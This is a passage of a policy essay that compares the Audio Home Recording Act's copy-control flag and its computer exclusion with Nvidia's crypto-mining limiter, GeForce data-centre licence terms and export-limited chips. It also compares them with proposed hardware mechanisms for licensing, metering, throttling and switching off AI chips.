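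The appeal depended on linked definitions in the Act. A digital audio recording device must be able to copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission. The Act defines such a recording as a physical object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them. A music CD qualifies, but a computer's hard drive does not, because it also contains word processors, appointment diaries and other programs unrelated to the music. The Act separately excludes any object that contains computer programs, apart from instructions needed to play the sounds. The Rio could copy only from a hard drive, so it did not copy directly from a digital musical recording.

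The RIAA also argued that the Rio could copy a transmission indirectly, since someone could record a song from the radio, store it on a computer and send it to the Rio. O'Scannlain rejected this reading because the Act covers a device that makes its own copy from a transmission, and the Rio could not do that. He pointed out that under the RIAA's reading, the Act would have regulated second-hand copies of radio broadcasts while leaving direct recording from the radio unrestricted.

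The lower court had worried that leaving out hard drives and computers would make the Act ineffective, since anyone could avoid its rules by copying a recording through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true, but wrote that "the Act seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". He relied mainly on the Act's text, reasoning that a computer is not a digital audio recording device because its primary purpose is to run programs and record the data they need. The Senate report supports that reading and shows that the senators knew computers could copy music.

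Adding SCMS to the Rio would have accomplished little, because MP3 files generally had no copyright codes and SCMS treats music without codes as an original. A Rio with SCMS could have marked its files as originals for other recorders to copy. The actual Rio could not pass its files on, so O'Scannlain concluded that it allowed less copying than SCMS would permit. He also thought the Rio served the Act's main purpose, personal use, because it only let owners carry files they already had.

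The decision extended the computer exclusion further than the Senate report had. The Rio was not a general-purpose machine, and people bought it to listen to audio, but it fell outside the rules because its files came from a computer's hard drive. The same reasoning applies to any player that can take music only from such a drive, even if its maker clearly intends it for music.

Computer owners may also lose legal protection because their machines fall outside the Act. The Act's bar on lawsuits protects consumers who make noncommercial copies with "such a device", meaning one of the recorders the Act covers. Read literally, it does not protect someone who copies an album on a computer. However, O'Scannlain quoted a House report that described the provision as protecting all noncommercial copying of music by consumers, and he did not have to decide whether it covers copying on a computer.

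### What the royalty receipts show

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses* lists $3,703,469.97 in royalties deposited for 2001. That would represent about $123 million of sales at transfer prices if it all came from blank media at 3%, or about $185 million if it all came from recorders at 2%, ignoring the minimum and maximum payments. The total was less than 0.4% of the $1 billion that the record industry had claimed to lose each year. The president of the Songwriters Guild had correctly told the House that the royalty would only partially compensate musicians and copyright owners.

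Green told the House that he would not be surprised if the scheme cost more to run than it raised, but the costs the Copyright Office listed for 2001 were about 2% of the deposits. They were about $26,000 for licensing and $49,000 for the arbitration panels that settle disputes over the money. These figures leave out whatever manufacturers and claimants spent on accountants and lawyers.

One year's receipts are not enough to work out how much money the computer exclusion cost musicians. DAT and MiniDisc recorders never became popular with American consumers, so there were fewer machines to charge for than the industry had hoped. This would have reduced receipts even if computers had been unable to copy music. The most direct effect of the exclusion was that computer owners could burn albums on data discs without any royalty being due.

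The effect of file sharing is harder to separate from that of the exclusion. File sharing ran on computers, so the exclusion helped make it possible without SCMS. But a song that stays on a hard drive needs no blank disc, so a royalty on every CD-R in the country would have raised nothing from it. Streaming had not yet replaced people's music collections in 2001, so it can't explain that year's low figure, but it helps explain why few people have bought recorders or blank music discs since. Isolating the effect of the exclusion would require knowing how many data discs people filled with music in those years, and how many of those people would have bought music discs if they had no alternative.

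People continued to claim the royalties even though the sums were small. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of 2013 Digital Audio Recording Royalty Funds* (2016) dealt with royalties from 2013, after the Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies had settled with all but five of the other claimants to the sound recordings fund. The U.S. Copyright Office's *statutory licensing fiduciary assets*, a statement for fiscal 2022, still lists digital audio recording among the royalties the office collects.

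### A failed scheme or the price of a deal

One reading of this history is that leaving computers out of the Act defeated the scheme, because they became the machines most people used to copy music. Another is that Congress could not have passed the Act without leaving them out.

Diamond argued for the second reading in court. It produced a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations, and asserted that the exclusion was part of a careful compromise and that the computer industry would have vigorously opposed the bill without it. O'Scannlain reported this in a footnote as Diamond's assertion and made no finding. The earlier record partly supports Diamond, since the computer industry asked for changes and got them, and both Roach and Sherman told the House Judiciary Committee that the bill should leave personal computers alone. The record does not prove that the industry would have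 blocked the Act.

Applying the recorder rules to computers would also have been a bad deal for most computer owners. The $8 maximum royalty would have applied to a $2,000 office computer, which would also have needed SCMS, even if nobody ever played a song on it. Congress therefore had a sensible reason to exclude computers in 1992, regardless of the computer industry's threats.

The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports much of both. Congress left computers out on purpose, after Lebow had described the risk. The limit on copying copies then lost much of its value, because it applied to stereo recorders but not to home computers. The protection from lawsuits held up better, because it did not depend on controlling every machine. That protection was also the first purpose the Senate committee gave for the bill.

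Congress did not set a date for revisiting the question. Jessica Litman, a law professor at Wayne State University, suggested that the SCMS requirement should expire after a time so Congress could see how it had worked. Roach thought this impractical because manufacturers would build SCMS into their chips and could not easily plan for its removal. Hughes told Litman that an expiry date was unnecessary, since Congress could change the law whenever it became outdated.

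## Usage limits that chip makers have already set on graphics processors

A maker of graphics processors keeps some control over its products after selling them, whereas amending the Audio Home Recording Act would not have altered the recorders people had already bought. The maker designs the chip, writes the firmware and keeps updating the driver, the program through which an operating system uses the graphics card. In 2021 Nvidia used this control to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, and the next year it lifted the limit from cards customers already owned. The company has also restricted gaming cards by contract and designed slower versions of its AI chips for China.

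### The cryptocurrency-mining limiter

Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum relied on miners, who competed to add the next batch of transactions to its public ledger. A miner's computer ran the data through a calculation called a hash, changing the input slightly each time until a result met a target. The first miner to succeed earned new coins. A good graphics card can make tens of millions of attempts a second, so miners wanted the same cards as gamers, and there were not enough for both.

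Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced a limit on cryptocurrency mining in February 2021. It applied to the RTX 3060, an upcoming card in the company's GeForce gaming line. The card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate, the number of mining attempts per second, by around 50%. Games would still run at full speed.

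Halving the hash rate can cut a miner's profit by more than half. Suppose a card earns $4 a day in coins and uses $1 of electricity, for a profit of $3. At half the hash rate it earns $2, and if it still uses $1 of electricity, the profit falls to $1 and the card takes three times as long to pay for itself.

In the same post, Nvidia announced a separate product for miners, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). It had no limiter, but it also had no display outputs and did not render graphics. According to Nvidia, these chips did not meet the specifications for a GeForce card, so selling them to miners did not reduce the supply of GeForce cards for gamers.

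The CMP cards were not very good at mining. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared Nvidia's figures for them with miners' figures for gaming cards. The fastest CMP model, the 90HX, made 86 million attempts a second and drew 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 gaming card made 98 million and drew 224 watts. AnandTech concluded that the mining cards made financial sense only if they were really cheap, around $600 for the 90HX.

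That comparison used gaming cards without a limiter. At half speed, the RTX 3080 would make 49 million attempts a second. If its power use stayed the same, it would do less work per watt than the 90HX. If the limiter covered more than the RTX 3060, it therefore made Nvidia's own mining product more competitive.

In May 2021, Nvidia's Matt Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have the limiter too. They would be labelled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, so that shoppers could tell them from earlier cards. The limit did not apply "to cards already purchased", according to the company's statement in Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*. PCWorld reported that the RTX 3090, at the top of the range, would not get the limiter either.

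Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the mining limit. It then gave PC Gamer a fuller statement for *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, citing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. In a handshake, components check each other before they work together. The first version of the limit worked for less than a month, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, and Nvidia released a revised one for cards shipped from mid-May. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* described one of the changes, which was firmware that required a minimum version of the driver.

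### What the limiter could recognise

The card's model and firmware version served as the flag. The driver read them and, if they identified a restricted card, slowed it down whenever its work looked like Ethereum mining. The RTX 3090, the CMP range and earlier cards were exempt.

Unlike the CD-R rule, Nvidia's mining limit depended on what the owner was doing, because the driver could distinguish mining from gaming on the same card. Gamers needed no exemption, nor did people using their cards for weather simulation or deep learning, two of the uses Nvidia mentioned in its post.

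But the driver could slow down only the work it recognised. It also slowed the mining of Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum with a nearly identical algorithm. A currency with a very different algorithm would have lacked the attributes that Nvidia described in February.

The exemption for mining cards also differed from the one for professional CD recorders, which let people use a computer's burner in place of a home stereo recorder. A CMP card could not replace a gaming card because it had no port for a monitor. Nvidia wanted to protect the supply of gaming cards and did not object to mining itself, so exempting a product for professional miners did not undermine the limit.

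The RTX 3090 is harder to reconcile with that aim. It was a gaming card, but it was also the fastest card for mining in AnandTech's comparison, at 121 million attempts a second, so miners who could afford one still competed with gamers for it.

### How the limit ended

Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. Soon after, Nvidia released Windows and Linux drivers that no longer activated the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. That report relied on a Reddit user, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* confirmed it with a test, in which an RTX 3080 Ti mining Ethereum Classic went from 75 million attempts a second with the old driver to more than 103 million with the new one.

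Nvidia may have dropped the limiter because few people still wanted to mine on these cards. This is a simpler explanation than the one some people suspected, that Nvidia wanted to clear old stock. PC Gamer's test also gives a reason to doubt that suspicion, since it found that mining was nowhere near profitable even at the higher speed.

It is hard to tell whether the limiter got more cards to gamers while it was in force. The supply of chips and the price of Ethereum's currency were also changing, and either could have affected how many cards reached the shops and who bought them.

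### A contract that keeps gaming cards out of data centres

Nvidia had already restricted its gaming cards through their driver licence. Around the start of 2018, it added a clause headed "No Datacenter Deployment" to the licence for its GeForce and Titan drivers (The Register, 2018). A copy of the licence dated 31 December 2017 did not have the clause. The clause barred customers from using the software in a data centre except for blockchain processing, which includes cryptocurrency mining.

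The restriction applies to the driver. Nvidia sells the card outright, and its software licence expressly excludes that sale. But the card needs the driver to work as intended, and the licence takes effect when a customer downloads or installs it. Someone who bought a card in 2017 and updated the driver a few months later would have accepted a restriction that did not exist when they paid for the card.

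Nvidia said the reason was that it had not built GeForce and Titan cards for data centres. According to Data Center Dynamics, many people thought the real purpose was to make customers buy the company's Tesla cards, which were similar but more expensive. Fortune (2018) put the price of a high-end GeForce card at more than $700 and that of the Tesla V100 at nearly $10,000. Both explanations may be true, since a card designed for a home computer might be a poor choice for a server room and also threaten sales of a more expensive product.

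Nvidia's current driver licence, dated February 2025, is stricter. It prohibits data-centre use of GeForce and Titan software and no longer makes an exception for blockchain. It also forbids users from bypassing any technical limitation in the software. If they break the terms, the agreement ends automatically and they must destroy their copies. An older licence with the blockchain exception was still on Nvidia's website in July 2026, so the applicable terms may depend on the driver.

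Neither version defines a data centre. According to Fortune, an Nvidia spokesperson told The Register that most academic projects were too small to count as one, and that the company would "work with" people using the cards outside the licence. A university with a few dozen gaming cards in a server room would therefore have to ask Nvidia or guess whether it was in breach.

This arrangement has a rule and, in the older version, an exempt class, but it has no flag. The licence does not describe any device that checks where the card is. Users agree to give Nvidia information it reasonably requests to verify their compliance, but Nvidia has to know whom to ask. In the meantime, a gaming card runs just as fast in a data centre.

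### Slower chips for China

In Nvidia's export versions, by contrast, the limit is entirely in the product. Soon after the US export controls of October 2022, the company began selling the A800 in China. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* described it as essentially the banned A100 with slower connections to other chips, a handicap when many chips train one model together. The A800's connections ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the H800, a version of the later H100, had its connection speed cut by about half, according to Data Center Dynamics.

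Nvidia told AI Business that the A800 would always meet the US limit and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The limit therefore caps the chip's speed for every use instead of blocking particular uses.

The cap did not stop Chinese developers from training leading models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H800*. The run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks if all the chips worked continuously, compared with 30.8 million chip-hours for Meta's Llama 3. The models and training methods differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the slower links, and DeepSeek might have finished sooner on H100s.

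The US government could not tighten the limit on chips it had already allowed into China, so when it extended its controls to the A800 and H800 in 2023, the change affected only future sales. Nvidia had to design new products, the H20, L20 and L2, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance. The government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher described in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, although the chip itself had not changed.

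The US later let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, subject to a 25% tariff. In November 2026 the company's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it would stop these sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The RTX PRO 5500, a card for the high-end desktop computers that engineers and designers use, is among the most powerful Nvidia products that Chinese companies can still buy legally. Weimob, a Chinese marketing company, plans to put about 5,000 of them in a computing cluster and lease out the spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). The GeForce clause does not cover this cluster because the RTX PRO 5500 is not a GeForce card.

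ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of the cards for over $35 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* reported that orders had doubled in value and far exceeded supply. Customers who expect a shortage may order more than they need, so these figures probably overstate what the companies would use.

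### Commercial motives and changes after sale

Nvidia had a commercial reason to set each of these limits, but the reasons would not all last equally long:

| | Mining limiter | GeForce data-centre term | Export versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Gamers, and Nvidia as the seller of separate mining cards | Nvidia, as the seller of more expensive data-centre chips | The US government, and Nvidia, which keeps some sales in China |
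| Nvidia's reason to keep it working | Lasts while miners compete with gamers for cards | Lasts while data-centre chips cost much more | Lasts while the export rule does, since a chip that could exceed the limit would need a licence or be banned |
| Can it change after sale? | Yes, through a new driver | The terms can change with a new driver, but the card does not | No, by design |

Nvidia's treatment of miners shows how closely such limits follow the market. In 2018 Nvidia allowed customers to use GeForce cards in data centres only for mining, but three years later it chose mining as the one use to slow down. The data-centre term has lasted longer, and the business it protects now brings in most of Nvidia's revenue. For the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion, or 93%, from data centres.

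Nvidia's interests only partly match the government's on the export versions of its chips. The company needs each chip to stay within the legal limit, but it earns more the closer the chip comes to that limit. If officials set the limit too high, Nvidia has no commercial reason to stay well below it.

These cases show that a chip maker can limit its products by model, by contract and by the kind of work a customer is doing, when this helps it sell different products to different buyers. They are weak evidence of how well a limit designed for security from the start would work. The mining limiter only had to deter enough miners for more gamers to find cards, so a few thousand cards mining at full speed would have mattered little. But a few thousand unrestricted chips could be enough to defeat a limit meant to stop a developer from training a leading model, as DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s suggest.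 A government might therefore pay for protected hardware that Nvidia had no reason to put in a $700 gaming card.

Forbidden AI training would also be harder to recognise than Ethereum mining. Miners all had to run the same published algorithm, or the network would have rejected their results, whereas AI developers can write a training program however they like.

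## Proposed usage limits for AI chips, compared with the disc flag

Most published designs for limiting AI chips make the chip stop when its permission runs out, so it does not have to detect forbidden work. This is simpler than Nvidia's attempt to distinguish Ethereum mining from other graphics card work. The designs differ mainly in where the check takes place and how much data the checking circuit can access.

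### Offline licensing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an offline licensing scheme with three parts. A licence sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The licence is a small file that the chip reads, and is unrelated to the export licence that a seller gets from a government.

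*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips already sold. Each licence contains one chip's identity number, the licence's own serial number, and a number of clock cycles (ticks of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step). A regulator signs each licence with its private key.

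When the chip starts up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, then looks in its memory for a licence. It accepts a licence only if the regulator's signature is valid, the identity number matches its own, and the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used. It records the serial number so the same licence cannot be used twice, and adds the licensed cycles to its allowance. The owner can then run anything. Each cycle reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it sends an error message and does not compute.

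Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a stolen chip with one fresh licence would run for just under seven days.

This licence has a budget but no expiry date, so an owner could build up a reserve of unused licences. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that the owner has used earlier licences before issuing more. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), describes offline licences with both a budget and an expiry date. An expiry date is harder to enforce in hardware, because the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot reset, whereas a budget needs only a counter.

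*Resourced Authority* also separates a slow online process from a fast one on the chip. Online, an authority decides how much computation to allow and signs the licence. The chip then counts the work without a network connection. No licence can raise the budget above a ceiling fixed in the hardware. The budget has to be in units that hardware can count, such as arithmetic operations, running time, or tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

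Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use. Petrie expected the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter because it would only need to switch chips on or off, not tell one kind of work from another. As a result, a cycle used for a weather forecast would count the same toward the limit as one used to train a dangerous model.

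O'Gara and colleagues list several finer measures that a meter could track, including how often a chip uses its circuits for high-precision arithmetic, how much data moves between chips, and how much energy they use. The amount of data moving between chips would give some indication of whether an owner had joined many of them together to train one model. Modern GPUs already track many of these quantities.

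The minimal design would somewhat inconvenience even approved owners. A chip loses the unused part of its licence when it powers down, so a restart halfway through a week-long licence would lose three and a half days. Petrie also guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits in the tamper-resistant memory that records used licences. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years at one licence a week. A regulator could issue larger licences less often, but a refusal would then take longer to take effect.

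Petrie does not say who should issue the licences, except that it probably should not be the chip maker, which might fear bad publicity from turning customers down. The chip maker could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved. An owner whose chips were in an isolated data centre could email a list of identity numbers.

Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as a scheme that requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have. It shows that a chip can read a licence and act on it, but it is weaker evidence that a government scheme would work. A customer who wants an extra feature can pay Intel for it, while a smuggler has no legitimate way to get a licence and much more reason to attack the licence check.

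### Embedded off-switches

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) later proposed moving the check out of the firmware and into the chip's circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a simple but essential part of the chip's ordinary work. For example, a block might control a junction that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the block has no permission, the junction stops working and the chip produces wrong results.

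A block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the authority that approves the chip's use. The authority signs the nonce and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuits. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation the block permits.

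Each signature is valid for only one nonce, so an old licence stops working once the block generates a new one. The nonces are 128 bits long. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, all renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion nonces, and the chance that a new one would match any of them is about 1 in 10²⁵.

A remote command to turn a chip off could fail, because the owner controls which signals reach the chip and the authority may not know where it is. In Petrie's design, the chip therefore stops when it receives no signal from the authority, just as a train brakes when the driver lets go of a dead man's handle.

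The extra circuits would take up little space. Most of each block is the signature checker, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows just under 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100.

Ansari thinks the allowance for each block is tight, because smartcards and payment terminals have needed a lot of extra circuitry to protect similar calculations. But blocks twice the size would still use only 1% of the H100's transistors, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Designers would also have to fit thousands of blocks into fast circuits without slowing them down, and a faulty block could stop a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

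Data-centre operators may object to the nonces too, since every renewal sends data out of the building. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes, but at 16 bytes a nonce, a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. That is tiny for a data centre, but some operators keep their machines off outside networks, and they would have to trust that the numbers were random and contained no hidden information about their work.

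The public key in the blocks is as permanent as the U1 bit, because the factory builds it into the circuits. U1 permanently sets a disc's status, but the authority can approve a chip and refuse it days later, because the key fixes only whose decisions count. A government could transfer control to another body by giving it the private key, but it could not change the public key in the chips.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

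The third design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), adds a second processor to monitor what the chip is doing, which neither of Petrie's licensing designs does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research funding agency ARIA, describes the design.

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and some of what is happening inside the chip. A protective enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If its sensors detect an intrusion, they trigger a mechanism that wipes the processors' secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

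The guarantee processor can be set up just to produce evidence. Suppose three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to the same model. Their guarantee processors sign a record of each contribution, which Petrie and colleagues call a receipt, and combine the receipts into a statement that the model took 9 units. The owner could then prove to a regulator that the total was below 10 without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Chips that count only their own cycles cannot provide this proof. If 1,000 chips each put 10²² operations into one model, the total reaches the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but each chip's count would be the same if they had worked on 1,000 separate projects.

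The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. It might block training runs above a certain size, or require regular safety tests and stop the training if the model fails one. It could also require an operating licence for particular kinds of work or for any use of the chip. The chip's owner could set the rules, as could a government or a group of states that had to agree on every change.

A flexHEG chip's rules and firmware can both change after sale. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might have to install an update every three months or else block the chip. The disc standard provides no way to correct a mistake in a batch of discs after it leaves the factory, but it gives nobody the power to make those discs stop working later. To limit the power to disable AI chips, flexHEG chips could fall back on a basic set of rules when a licence expired, which Petrie and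 colleagues compare to a "bill of rights". These rules might allow small groups of chips to keep running, or any chip to run particular programs that an authority had already approved.

The original idea behind flexHEG was for chips to enforce an agreed set of rules automatically, without any authority needing to know where they were or what they were doing. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Many safety rules are too vague for a processor to check, and nobody could justify complete trust in such a device before it had been widely used. They now expect early versions to need physical inspections and a register of who owns each chip, which would reduce the privacy the design was meant to provide.

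*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers where to put the guarantee processor. Building it into the AI chip would give the best protection, but this requires the manufacturer's help and cannot be done for chips already in use. Another option is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. It already handles the traffic between machines, many controllers can encrypt that traffic, and a company other than the chip's maker can supply a replacement. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small general-purpose processors that new firmware might adapt for this purpose, though a proprietary chip would be harder for outsiders to audit.

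Checking the work would take computing power. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, and a guarantee processor that repeated one unit's work would need about half a percent of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne would accept a rise in data-centre costs of 1% to 2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulations required it. These figures are rough guesses about what buyers would tolerate. Ansari points out that no published work has measured how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

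### Counters already on the chip

The cheapest design to build would use meters that chips already have. Ansari, drawing on an analysis by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reports that the H100 contains performance counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory use, power and the data it exchanges with other chips. Engineers use such counters to find out why a program is slow. A manufacturer could add logic that compared a counter with a maximum value from a licence, which would give the chip a usage limit without an entirely new meter. The U1 check is similarly cheap to build because a CD recorder already reads that part of the groove.

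But performance counters were not designed to resist an owner who wants a false reading, and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari considers metering with these counters the weakest of the metering designs against a determined opponent, and would use it for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate. For international agreements, Ansari prefers a guarantee processor in an enclosure.

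Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the counters with independent measurements, such as electricity use. If a counter recorded an idle week while the chip drew full power, an inspector would have reason to investigate.

### How close these designs are to working

Ansari's taxonomy of 20 mechanisms, published in April 2026, covers seven for monitoring chips, six for verifying claims about them and seven for enforcing rules. Ansari rates each on a four-step scale:

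- **Currently deployable:** working prototypes or products exist.
- **Near-term:** engineers still have work to do, but it needs no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative:** it is a concept without a clear way to build it.

On-chip metering, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences are at the third step. Remote disablement is also at that step technically, but Ansari rates it as politically speculative because few countries would want a foreign power to be able to turn off their computers. Limits on how fast chips can communicate are speculative if they have to be part of the chip.

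The enforcement measures at the top of the scale are administrative and don't require a new kind of chip. They include export controls, legal duties to report large training runs, and a cloud company's ability to close a customer's account.

Petrie's firmware timetable was much more optimistic than these ratings. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, since public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Petrie and Ansari were mostly applying different standards. Petrie accepted that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version and hoped that they would be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. Ansari's lower rating is for enforcement that could withstand a capable opponent, but Ansari rates licensing built on existing commercial security features as near-term.

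The usual estimate for developing hardware that can resist tampering by its owner comes from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which put the work at 18 months to 4 years if leading chip firms were closely involved. Ansari adds about 4 more years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread. If firms started in January 2027, the chips would reach that point between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

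Petrie and Aarne estimated a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years, by a different method. They allowed 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. The second stage is shorter than Ansari's because computing power has been growing so quickly that each generation of chips soon provides more of it than the last. If that growth slowed, old chips without limits would matter for longer.

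Both estimates predate the most recent AI systems, which may speed up chip design and testing. Those systems would do less to shorten the second stage, since companies will keep using expensive chips that still work.

Few parts of these designs have been built in hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which could help identify the type of work the chip is doing. The prototype tests only the measurement part of the system.

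In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and two colleagues at Princeton University looked for a way to slow an AI chip by varying amounts, since a full shutdown also stops harmless work. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running the calculations behind several language models and reduced the chip's access to different parts of its memory.

A language model first processes the user's prompt, then produces its answer one token at a time. A different control worked best for each stage. Cutting the L2 cache, a shared store of recently used data, to an eighth of its size reduced speed in the first stage by up to 80% and hardly affected the second. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced speed in the second stage by 80% and hardly affected the first. The controls needed fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, and the chip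 settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond.

These results suggest that the throttle would be one of the easier parts to build, although a simulation cannot reveal every problem a real chip would have. Ma and Forzani tested running models but not training them, and they left the decision about when to slow a chip to other work. Their controls can distinguish two stages of computation, but both stages occur whether the model is answering a nurse or a criminal.

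### The disc flag beside the chip designs

No public proposal for AI chips appears to copy the U1 scheme literally. None of Ansari's 20 mechanisms is a permanent, unsigned mark from the factory that another device reads before it decides whether to proceed. The table compares U1 with the four designs:

| | U1 bit | Offline licensing | Embedded off-switches | flexHEG | Existing performance counters |
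|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the mark sits** | In the groove of a blank disc | In a signed file that the chip's firmware reads | In signed replies to blocks throughout the chip | In rules and licences on a guarantee processor | In a maximum value that the chip compares with its counters |
| **Who sets it** | The disc manufacturer | A regulator | Whoever holds the private key, such as a regulator or several states | The owner, a government or a group of states | Whoever issues the licence |
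| **Is it authenticated?** | No; it has only an error check | Yes, by digital signature | Yes, usually by digital signature | Yes, by digital signature | Only if the licence has a signature |
| **Can it expire or change?** | No | The budget runs out, and new firmware can change the rule | The allowance runs out and returns to zero at power-off; the public key is permanent | Yes, both rules and licences | Yes, if a new licence can change the maximum |
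| **What the device refuses** | Recording on a disc with U1 = 0, if it is a consumer recorder | All computation without a valid licence | The essential operations that each block controls | Whatever the rules forbid | Work above the maximum |
| **Who is exempt** | Professional recorders | No class of users, but chips without the firmware escape the rule | No class of users, but chips without the blocks escape the rule | Possibly small groups of chips and approved programs | Not specified |

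The entries for exempt users are the least settled because the designers focused on the mechanism and left most of the policy open. CNAS would apply operating licences mainly to data-centre chips, leaving most consumer GPUs outside the scheme.

The closest equivalent to the disc flag is a small part of flexHEG, the list of approved programs. An authority could sign a particular AI model, together with its safeguards, as safe to run even on a chip without a current licence. The chip would then check the material it was given for a mark, as a recorder checks a disc. Only the authority could produce the mark, because it would contain a signature. The mark would also apply to one exact model, whereas U1 does not indicate what the buyer will record.

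Petrie and colleagues call these approvals irrevocable and recognise the danger. People may discover what a model can do only long after its release, when it would be difficult to withdraw permission from chips already in use. Permanently approving the wrong model could do far more damage than a disc with the wrong value of U1, which might cost the music industry a few cents. That risk helps to explain why the main chip designs rely on permissions that expire.

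### What a single fixed bit could express

A factory could permanently set a bit to 1 on data-centre chips and 0 on gaming cards, and servers could refuse to connect large numbers of cards marked 0. This would closely copy the CD-R scheme, with the card in place of the disc and the server in place of the recorder. The hardware would enforce roughly what Nvidia requires of customers only through its GeForce licence. O'Gara and colleagues think chip companies might welcome mechanisms that help them enforce such terms.

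The bit could also mark chips for sale in certain countries, but it could not show where a chip was. If a company moved to another country or turned out to be a front for a smuggler, its chips would still carry the old value.

A single bit also can't store an amount. The 10¹⁵ cycles in Petrie's sample licence take 50 bits to write in binary, and a counter that could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would need 84. A modern chip can easily store a few dozen extra bits, so size is the easiest of these limitations to remove. Updating the number securely as the chip runs is harder because, unlike a permanent mark, it requires a meter.

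Even a large and changeable mark would not reveal what a chip was being used for. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. The sum 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 is 22 whether the numbers come from a scan of a tumour or from the genome of a dangerous virus. To allow the tumour calculation and block the virus one, a chip would need information besides the numbers.

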